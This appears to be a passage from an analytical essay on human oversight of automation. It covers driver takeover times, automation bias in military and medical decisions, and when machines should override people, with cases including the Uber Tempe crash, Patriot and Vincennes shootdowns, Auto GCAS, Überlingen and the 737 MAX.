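Researchers haven't agreed on a better number than 7 seconds. The time budgets recommended in the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate in the preprint range from 5 to 15 seconds, because the experiments used different drivers, situations and measures of success. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers’ Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* (2025) acknowledges considerable debate about the best lead time but uses 7 seconds.

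Liang and colleagues propose that cars adapt the time budget to the driver by predicting the takeover time and adding a buffer. A longer buffer should improve outcomes up to a point, but if the warning comes far too early, drivers may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm.

Adapting the time budget to each driver seems better than using one number for everyone, but the car would need to predict the slow responses, which are the hardest to predict. Recognising that a driver is slow also doesn't give them more time. If an obstacle is already 7 seconds away, the car has to slow down or deal with it by itself. Adaptive budgets therefore help most when the car can detect the need for a handover long in advance, such as at the end of a motorway.

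Some cars on the road give far less warning than any of these proposals. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations where their steering systems reached their limits. One car warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Both times are shorter than the lowest average in the 129 studies. A driver who waited for the warning would almost certainly react too late, so drivers of these cars have to watch the road and notice the problem themselves.

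The same article wrongly describes 2.72 seconds as the minimum that people generally consider necessary for a safe takeover. The number is an average of averages. Many drivers need longer, and a driver who starts to steer after 2.72 seconds isn't necessarily safe.

### Why watching makes people slower

In the BMW experiment, the manual drivers reacted in about half the time the others needed, even though they got no warning. They were already looking at the road, and they knew what the car was doing because they were driving it. Gold and colleagues link the difference to effects researchers had known about for decades, and cite two classic works.

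The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the emergencies nobody planned for. This has two ironic consequences:

- Operators lose their skills because they rarely control the process by hand. But they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.
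- Operators have to monitor a system because it may fail, but even motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens.

Making the automation more reliable can make both problems worse. If a system fails once a year instead of once a day, its operators get less practice and have less reason to stay alert. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

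In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. They varied the amount of automation, and at some point the program failed. People who had relied on the automation then took longer to decide and had a poorer understanding of the situation. The loss was smaller if they had kept more of the decision-making themselves.

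Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had shifted from actively working on the task to passively receiving information. This is the *out-of-the-loop* problem. It means that keeping a driver's eyes on the road may not be enough. The driver will notice a lorry ahead sooner, but may not be thinking about how to avoid it. Taking part in the task also shortens the time they need to understand the situation and choose a response.

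The analysis of 129 studies offers some support for requiring drivers to watch. Its statistical model predicts an average takeover time of 1.62 seconds for cars that require constant monitoring, compared with 2.15 seconds for more automated cars in otherwise similar conditions. But this gain of about half a second is small if the driver is likely to stop watching after 20 minutes.

### Tempe, second by second

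The operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had to watch a system that usually worked. The NTSB found that the operator was on her second loop of an established test route. The timeline below combines the NTSB's findings with press reports from Smart Cities Dive and DeepLearning.AI's case summary, *Blind Spot*.

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg roughly 110 metres ahead | Has her eyes off the road for an extended period |
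| 1.5 | Plans to swerve around her, treating her as a stationary object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent but doesn't brake hard | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Holds back any strong response | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alerts the operator that it is slowing down | Has not yet steered |
| 0.02 | Still moving at about 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The car had approached at 45 mph. To stop from that speed at 8 metres per second squared, the operator would have had to brake fully from about 1.3 seconds before impact. That was about 4.3 seconds after the car first detected Herzberg, well above the average takeover time in the experiments. This fits the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, although it was night and a person might not have seen her as soon as the sensors detected her.

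The operator was allowed to brake throughout, but she was never aware of Herzberg while there was still time to stop. For about the first four seconds, there was time, but she didn't know Herzberg was there. When she looked up and could see Herzberg, it was already about 0.3 seconds too late to stop, even with an instant reaction. If she had needed 0.7 seconds to react and then braked fully, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 34 mph instead of 39.

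The alert came when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg, probably too late for anyone even to move a foot to the brake pedal. The car had detected her early enough to warn the operator, but it repeatedly changed its classification of her. According to *Blind Spot*, it also reset its tracking each time, so it didn't register that she was moving into its path.

The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, which is paying too little attention to a system because it usually works. The agency found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or taken effective measures against it. Fortune (2019) reports that the company had removed the second operator less than five months before the crash.

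Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is the company's own claim about a crash it had already studied. If the claim is right, better software would have prevented the crash without anyone having to take over.

### Trained operators and other tasks

Many takeover studies use ordinary drivers, whereas air defence crews, pilots and plant operators train for their jobs. Training should make these operators faster, since even one previous takeover made drivers about a second faster. Liang and colleagues also cite data on 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, and calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds. Many of those drivers were probably professional testers who were already watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly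 a car's owner would take over while reading.

Practice helps most when people know in advance what the right response is. A crew can rehearse launching an interceptor until it takes hardly any time, but they still have to work out whether the contact is a missile or an airliner. The driving experiments don't measure how long this kind of judgement takes, since a crashed car in the lane is easy to recognise. The professional pilots of Air France Flight 447 had minutes instead of seconds, yet they never worked out what was wrong with their aircraft.

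Laboratory studies may also underestimate how long people take to notice a problem. Drivers in Gold's study waited about 14 minutes for a takeover request, and those in Eriksson and Stanton's waited only 30 to 45 seconds between requests. A radar operator may watch for months without an attack. But a crew in a war zone has strong reasons to stay alert, so the studies could instead overestimate the time.

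The formula for the time budget therefore applies to other tasks, but the number of seconds doesn't. A navy that wants to know whether its crews can control a weapon should test them on that weapon, with unexpected and ambiguous contacts after long uneventful watches. It should record the slowest response times as well as the average, and whether crews identified the contact correctly, because a crew could approve every launch within two seconds without looking at the radar.

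## Do people under time pressure decide or only approve?

A crew that approves every launch within two seconds meets almost any time limit, but its speed doesn't show whether it is deciding anything. A better test is whether the crew rejects at least some of the machine's bad recommendations while accepting most of its good ones, since people who only approve accept both.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. It leads to errors of *commission*, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of *omission*, when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice despite having good reason to accept it.

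Crews that accept fewer of a system's errors can also reject more of its correct answers. Suppose a system identifies 95 out of 100 radar contacts correctly. A crew that approves everything makes 5 mistakes. A more sceptical crew that decides for itself catches 3 of those 5 but also overrules the system on 10 contacts it had right, so it makes 12 mistakes.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five untimed practice rounds, participants did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

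In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The researchers randomized which description participants saw and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, which the study measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate rose from 20% for people with the least background to 25% for those with somewhat more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

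Self-confidence also affected how often participants changed their answer after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every practice round right. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, but they combined a time limit with a more obscured aircraft, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the time limit.

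The curve shows how much people rely on AI, which isn't the same as bias, because changing one's answer is sensible when the advice is right. Many participants also had little reason to trust their own judgment. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

### Are soldiers different?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

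The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. A statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Both groups appeared to reject correct advice far more often, cadets in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. But these figures probably include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct answer, so a participant who sensibly kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. If 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, and four in nine rounds came with AI advice, there would be 1,560 easier rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 that Kahn and colleagues counted.

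The result for wrong advice is more convincing, and it fits the idea that training helps. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was well tested, whereas testing made hardly any difference to the civilians. But people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but the academy may select people who are less easily swayed.

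### What a deadline changes

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. To test the effect of time pressure, they set a time limit for half of the images.

The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. But they also abandoned correct estimates because of wrong ones from the AI, at a rate of about 7%. This didn't happen more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

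The probable reason is that the experts moved further towards the AI's number. Rosbach and colleagues measured this as:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Here, I is the expert's initial estimate, A is the AI's advice and F is the final estimate. If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI's advice is 60% and the expert settles on 50%, reliance is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Reliance was significantly higher with a time limit, and lower among experts with more professional experience.

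Some earlier studies found that people rely more on automation under time pressure, while others found that they rely less. The order in which people receive information may partly explain the difference. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experiments that suggest this. In one, participants saw an AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to correct for it enough when it was wrong. In the other, participants first made their own decision, and those with less time were less likely to change it when the AI disagreed.

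A deadline therefore seems to make people stick with whichever judgement came first. Showing the AI's advice immediately risks automation bias. Having people commit to their own judgement first uses up time and risks making them distrust the advice too much. However, neither of the two experiments used experts.

Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children, with limited time to decide whether each child needed a life-saving intervention such as a blood transfusion. The clinicians were more likely to decide correctly when an AI summarised the case and recommended a decision than when they had no AI, even though some of its recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. The recommendation came at the end, so many clinicians had already formed a view and could check it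 against the AI's. Neither kind of support made them slower.

More thinking time doesn't always help. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that participants with more at stake deliberated longer but tended to defer more often to an AI that was wrong. The increase in deference was only a trend, so it needs confirming.

Workload also matters. According to Rosbach and colleagues, researchers have mainly found automation bias in people doing several tasks at once, although it also occurs with a single task, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to verify. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This resembles Bainbridge's irony about operators who rarely have to step in.

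### Sixteen patients and nine beds

Counting correct answers can't show whether people feel in control or whether the results reflect their values. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried to measure all of this.

Their 21 participants had no medical background but played a physician during a pandemic. In each session, 16 patients arrived in quick succession, and the participant had to send each one to intensive care, to a hospital ward or home. There were only three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Participants were to follow a simplified version of Dutch triage guidelines and use their own judgement where these gave no clear answer. The experiment took place in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon face such choices.

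Every participant first worked alone and then tried three ways of working with an AI agent, in random order:

- With *advice*, the agent showed statistics about other patients and recommended a decision, but the participant decided.
- With *division*, the participant gave some patients to the agent and dealt with the rest. The agent referred patients back if their scores were too close or if it couldn't give them the bed it preferred.
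- With *advance instruction*, the agent decided about every patient, based on the guidelines and on values the participant had stated beforehand.

The agent used these values to score each patient. It gave 1 to 3 points for the severity of their symptoms, then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. A score of 3 meant intensive care, at least 2 meant the ward, and anything lower meant going home. If a participant wanted to favour older people, women, married people and healthcare workers, a single 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness would get 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points. The agent would send him home, although his symptoms alone would have put him on the ward.

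The researchers split meaningful human control into three parts:

- *Subjective control* is the control people feel they have. Participants rated it in a questionnaire and also said how content they were with four of the decisions when they saw them again.
- *Normative control* is the ability to make the team follow outside rules. The measure was the proportion of decisions that complied with the guidelines, according to an experienced ambulance nurse.
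- *Moral control* is the ability to make the team act on one's own values. Each decision scored +1 if it fitted the participant's stated values, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it did neither.

They also measured *moral load*, the effort and discomfort of making moral choices, and used a simple health model to calculate how many patients survived.

| Measure | Did the ways of working differ? | Result |
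|---|---|---|
| Self-rated control | No | No significant difference |
| Contentment with decisions | No | No significant difference |
| Compliance with guidelines | Yes | Highest with division, then advice; advance instruction not significantly better than working alone |
| Fit with personal values | No | Close to zero throughout |
| Moral load | Yes | Lowest with advance instruction |
| Surviving patients | Yes | More with advice or division than with advance instruction |

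According to the paper's abstract, participants could exercise more control with advice or division. Their compliance supports this, but in their own ratings, people whose agent made every decision didn't report significantly less control than people who decided for themselves. With so few participants, a real difference could have gone undetected. Still, the result is another reason not to treat a feeling of control as evidence of control, as with the slow drivers in the steering experiment.

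Compliance is also imperfect evidence. A participant who approved every recommendation without reading it would score well if the advice was good, and Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that a team can follow the rules by coincidence. Sensible planning could also count against participants, because the nurse judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free. Some participants seem to have kept an intensive care bed empty for sicker patients who might arrive later.

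The moral measure apparently failed, since decisions didn't fit participants' stated values even when the agent was using those values to decide. Van den Bosch and colleagues think a few direct questions about age or marital status were too shallow to find out what participants really cared about.

Participants said they hadn't felt much time pressure, despite the rapid inflow. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to divide work than about how deadlines affect judgement. Dividing the work looks promising because the agent can handle routine cases and leave people more time for hard ones, provided it can distinguish the two.

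### Two crews, opposite mistakes

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the Tornado, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and had received no signal identifying it as friendly. The Patriot crew thought the missile was heading towards them and had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

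Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to automated settings. So the operators had learned their automation bias partly from their organisation.

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and took it for an F-14 fighter. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role.

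Aegis gave the crew of the Vincennes largely correct data, but people had to work out what kind of aircraft the data described, and they got it wrong. Kahn and colleagues seem to go too far in presenting this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The crew might have made the same mistake even if they had trusted the system completely. A display that made it obvious whether an aircraft was climbing or descending might have helped more than an order to trust the computer.

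| | Patriot, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine provided | A wrong classification | Largely correct data |
| What the crew did | Accepted it | Misread it |
| Time for the decision | About a minute | Less than four minutes |
| What might have helped | Doubting the machine | Relying on its data |

Neither following the machine nor overruling it whenever they are suspicious is a safe default for crews. Someone who studied only the Vincennes might tell crews to follow the machine, but the Patriot crew did that. Overruling it on suspicion, which might seem to be the lesson of the Patriot accidents, would not have helped on the Vincennes. Crews need independent evidence, such as a second sensor or contact with air traffic controllers, that lets them tell before the deadline when the machine is wrong.

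### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known claims about rushed approval in a recent war concern Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. He based the report on anonymous testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and according to the report the main check was whether the person was a man.

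The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine independently whether each target met the criteria in international law and the military's own rules. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, write in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required under their rules of engagement.

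Outsiders can't settle this without the military's records. The officers had direct experience but may not have known how other units worked, while the military had an interest in denying the claim. If the report is accurate, what the check covered matters at least as much as how long it took. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian.

The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to. Kahn and colleagues point out that when standing orders lead an operator to trust an algorithm too much, the mistake lies with the people who gave the orders, so the operator isn't showing automation bias. If commanders decided how much doubt was acceptable, they made the important decision, and analysts who approved targets quickly were carrying it out.

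The American military has also sped up its targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that in the 2026 war against Iran, the Maven Smart System, which combines and analyses battlefield data, got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This does not show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Commanders could use the time they gain to think or to approve more strikes. In earlier use, twenty people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq. That saves a lot of labour but leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

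### Can judgement wear away?

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that AI targeting systems progressively limit the capacities people need for moral judgement, even when a person gives the final approval. Schwarz considers this a deeper problem than wrong answers.

She argues that an AI targeting system, as a network of sensors, software, screens and people, affects what its operators notice and which options they consider. She therefore rejects the view that a weapon is a neutral tool that only serves its user's purposes. One example is ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times as fast as with manual methods. The operator still pulls the trigger, but chooses from a list of "objects of interest" that the software has already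 selected.

Schwarz identifies three limits on operators. They can't process as much data as the system (cognitive), can't fully see how it reached its suggestion (epistemic) and have too little time to reflect (temporal). She expects operators to adapt by reasoning more like the system, with its emphasis on speed and efficiency. They might then ask which target to attack first, but no longer whether to attack at all.

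The TNO experiment offers weak support. Participants felt less moral load when the agent made the decisions, and several said they felt less involved. But this is to be expected because they were making fewer decisions, and a single session can't show that anyone's moral judgement gradually weakened.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) take the opposing view in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, arguing that organisations can protect or restore judgement by reducing automation bias through training, design and better processes. Some evidence supports each of these. The West Point cadets followed less of the bad advice, the trauma clinicians made better decisions with a well-designed display, and the triage participants did best when they shared the workload with the agent. These results count against the idea that people inevitably end up approving whatever the system recommends.

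These studies only partly answer Schwarz, because most of their tasks tested whether people got the facts or the treatment right. The cadets had to say whose aircraft it was, but they didn't have to decide whether anyone should shoot it down. A crew could become excellent at spotting the machine's errors and still stop asking whether attacking a correctly identified target is worth the civilian deaths it would cause.

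Researchers could test Schwarz's claim directly by having operators work with a targeting system for several weeks. They would occasionally include a target that the system had identified correctly but that nobody ought to attack, such as a fighter standing among schoolchildren. If operators refused these targets less often as the weeks went by, that would be strong evidence for her claim. Her critics would have strong evidence if training, a better display or a lighter workload kept the refusal rate steady.

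## When should the machine have the final say?

A machine should have the final say when it has good evidence of danger, a person probably can't respond in time, and acting on a false alarm would do little harm. Systems that automatically pull a fighter aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground meet these conditions well. Most weapons don't meet the last condition, because firing on a false alarm can kill people.

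### Why people should keep final authority

The usual principle is that a human must have final authority over automation. Charles Billings defended it for aviation in the 1990s, and ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, adopted it in its human factors training manual. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

The best reason for the principle is that designers can't foresee everything. A driver may have to cross a solid line to let an ambulance through, and a car that always keeps to its lane would get in the way.

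People can also check a machine against what they see. If a dirty radar reports an obstacle on an empty road, the driver can see that the road is clear, but the car may have no other data to check the radar against.

Responsibility is another reason, since it would be unfair to let a computer overrule a pilot and then blame the pilot for the result.

These reasons all assume that the person has time to use their authority. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) argues that people can lack this time, so a machine should sometimes take over without asking, at least temporarily.

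### Warn the driver or brake?

In Inagaki and Sheridan's first case, a driver fails to do something necessary. The car ahead brakes sharply, and the distracted driver doesn't react. The car's computer first determines whether the situation is dangerous. If it is, the computer checks whether the driver is braking, and if not, it can either sound a warning or apply the brakes.

If the two judgements fail independently of each other, the chance that a warning prevents the accident is:

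P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)

Automatic braking removes the last factor. If the three probabilities were 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, a warning would prevent about 66% of these accidents and automatic braking about 94%.

The computer can also detect danger where there is none. This is equally likely whether the system warns the driver or brakes automatically, but needless emergency braking does more harm because the car behind may crash into the braking car.

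The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more data, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. Automatic braking can wait longer because it doesn't have to allow for the driver's reaction time.

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that the machine must intervene to avoid such accidents. The model doesn't quite establish this. It assumes that the brakes work whenever the computer triggers them, so leaving out the driver can only improve the result. It also doesn't compare the accidents that automatic braking prevents with the ones it causes.

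### Stopping a driver from changing lanes

In their second case, a driver is about to do something dangerous. The computer infers from frequent glances at the side mirror that the driver wants to change lanes, but a faster car is approaching from behind in the next lane. It can respond in three ways:

- A *warning* tells the driver not to change lanes.
- *Soft protection* makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can push through.
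- *Hard protection* ignores the driver's steering for a while.

Hard protection prevents the most accidents because it works even if the driver persists. But if the computer is wrong about the other car, hard protection also blocks a safe lane change, whereas with soft protection the driver only has to steer harder. Such mistakes are more likely here than with braking, because the computer has to infer what the driver intends, while it can easily detect whether someone is pressing the brake pedal.

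Inagaki and two colleagues compared warnings with intervention in a driving simulator, using a computer that never made mistakes. Warnings prevented fewer accidents than intervention because some drivers ignored them. Drivers accepted automatic braking but didn't fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it was safer. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but may resent one that stops them from doing what they want. Drivers would probably object more to a real computer, which would sometimes be wrong.

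### Comparing the losses

A simple rule can show when the benefits of acting outweigh the harm. It is an illustration and not part of Inagaki and Sheridan's model. The machine should act without permission if:

p · q · L_miss > (1 − p) · L_false

Here, p is the chance that the alarm is right, and q is the chance that the person will not respond in time. L_miss is the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts, and L_false is the loss if the machine acts on a false alarm. The left side is the expected loss from leaving the response to the person, and the right side is the expected loss from letting the machine act. The rule assumes that the machine's action always works and causes no loss when the alarm is right.

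With q = 0.6, L_miss = 100 and L_false = 20, the two sides of the rule are equal when the alarm has a 25% chance of being right. At 90%, they are 54 and 2, which favours acting. At 5%, they are 3 and 19, which favours leaving the decision to the person.

A machine that detects nearly every danger can still fall below that threshold, because dangers are rare. If only one in 10,000 moments on the road were dangerous, a car that detected 99% of dangers and raised a false alarm in 0.1% of safe moments would produce about ten false alarms for every correct one. Only about 9% of its alarms would be correct, so it shouldn't brake hard in response to a single alarm.

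Waiting usually helps. As the danger gets closer, the machine has more evidence and the person has less time, so both p and q tend to rise if the danger is real. The best moment to act is therefore often just before the action would stop working.

### Auto GCAS and the last 1.5 seconds

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a turn at more than 8 g, or eight times the normal force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet, and he couldn't respond when his instructor radioed him to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and made it climb.

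The system tracks the aircraft's position on a digital map of the terrain, predicts its path and compares the path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that a study for the Pentagon found the rate of crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground had not changed despite numerous warning systems. False alarms led pilots to switch the warnings off, and an unconscious or disoriented pilot couldn't respond to a correct warning.

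But pilots would also have rejected a system that kept interrupting them, since fighters often fly low on purpose. To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. An automatic recovery was acceptable if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. An aircraft descending at 200 metres per second falls 300 metres in that time, and all the system's errors about position, terrain and flight path have to fit within this margin.

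Acting late also makes the alarm more likely to be right. By then, almost any pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would already have pulled up, so the lack of a response is evidence that something is wrong.

The system's requirements reflect the same caution. In order of priority, it must do no harm, avoid interfering with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing collisions had come first, the system might have pulled up earlier, but more pilots might then have switched it off.

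### Can the pilot overrule it?

The developers first let pilots override Auto GCAS at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority, but they changed their minds after tests. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer on the project, explains in an entry by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, that an override of 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude.

They therefore blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery, but let the pilot pull up harder. A pilot can still switch the system off with a paddle on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. This is a good compromise because it prevents a confused movement from ruining the recovery while still letting the pilot stop it deliberately. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) counts the pilot's ability to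 intervene as part of doing no harm.

Pilots seem to have accepted Auto GCAS. Niedober and colleagues report that 65% of the test pilots surveyed chose the same maximum level of automation, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. These pilots had worked with the system, so they may have trusted it more than others would. Their acceptance fits Inagaki and Sheridan's suggestion, since Auto GCAS does what the pilot has failed to do.

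### How many pilots has it saved?

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Shapiro reports that the Air Force had expected it to save only 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s. In development tests that ended in 2010, it carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

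Whether an activation counts as a save is partly a matter of judgement, because nobody can be certain what the pilot would otherwise have done. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that the system activated in three incidents involving F-22 fighters. Lockheed Martin considered one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves.

A count of saves also leaves out any crashes the system helps cause. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, warn that pilots might fly more recklessly if they believe the system will always save them. The head-up display shows two arrows that move toward each other as a recovery approaches, and a pilot could use them to fly closer to the ground. The best test would be whether fewer pilots die per flying hour. Even so, having final authority would probably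 not have helped an unconscious pilot.

### Two orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend but leaves the flying to them.

According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, an air traffic controller noticed too late that a Tupolev and a Boeing were in danger of colliding, and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on board both aircraft, issued a command to climb in the Tupolev and a command to descend in the Boeing. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's crew first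 heard the command to descend.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The BFU's transcript includes the remarks "It says 'climb'" and "He is guiding us down". The crew had final authority over their aircraft, but this didn't help them decide which instruction to trust.

TCAS coordinates two aircraft, so an order that is safe if both crews obey it can be deadly if only one does. If the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the descending Tupolev might have passed below it, although the controller's order came too late to ensure the required distance. Letting each crew use its own judgement is therefore riskier than it looks. Both crews need to know in advance which order takes precedence.

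The BFU found that the rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. It also blamed the air traffic control company, which for years had tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. So the collision doesn't show that machines are generally better than controllers. But when two aircraft are less than a minute apart, a system that can coordinate both directly should take precedence over a controller who may have noticed the problem late.

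ICAO now agrees that pilots should follow TCAS over the controller, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, from a pilot's website. But crews may not follow even a clear rule under pressure. In a near-collision in 2011, one crew followed TCAS at first but then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of a Swiss investigation shared by a user of a pilots' forum (Squawk7777, 2013). The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

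### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS was supposed to push the nose down if the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down although the angle was not too steep.

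The pilots formally had final authority, because they could switch off the motor that MCAS used. But they first had to work out what was happening while the same faulty sensor was setting off a false stall warning. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash. The second crew switched off the motor, but at high speed they couldn't readjust the aircraft by hand, and they later switched the motor back on.

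These crashes show a weakness in the expected-loss rule. A machine can apply the rule only to its own estimate of p, and a broken sensor can make that estimate far too high. L_false was also very large, because pushing the nose down near the ground can destroy an aircraft that was flying normally. If L_false is 100 instead of 20 in the earlier example, the alarm needs at least a 62.5% chance of being right.

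A second sensor can help even if the computer can't tell which of the two is wrong. When they disagree, the computer can leave the controls alone and tell the pilots about the disagreement. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act.

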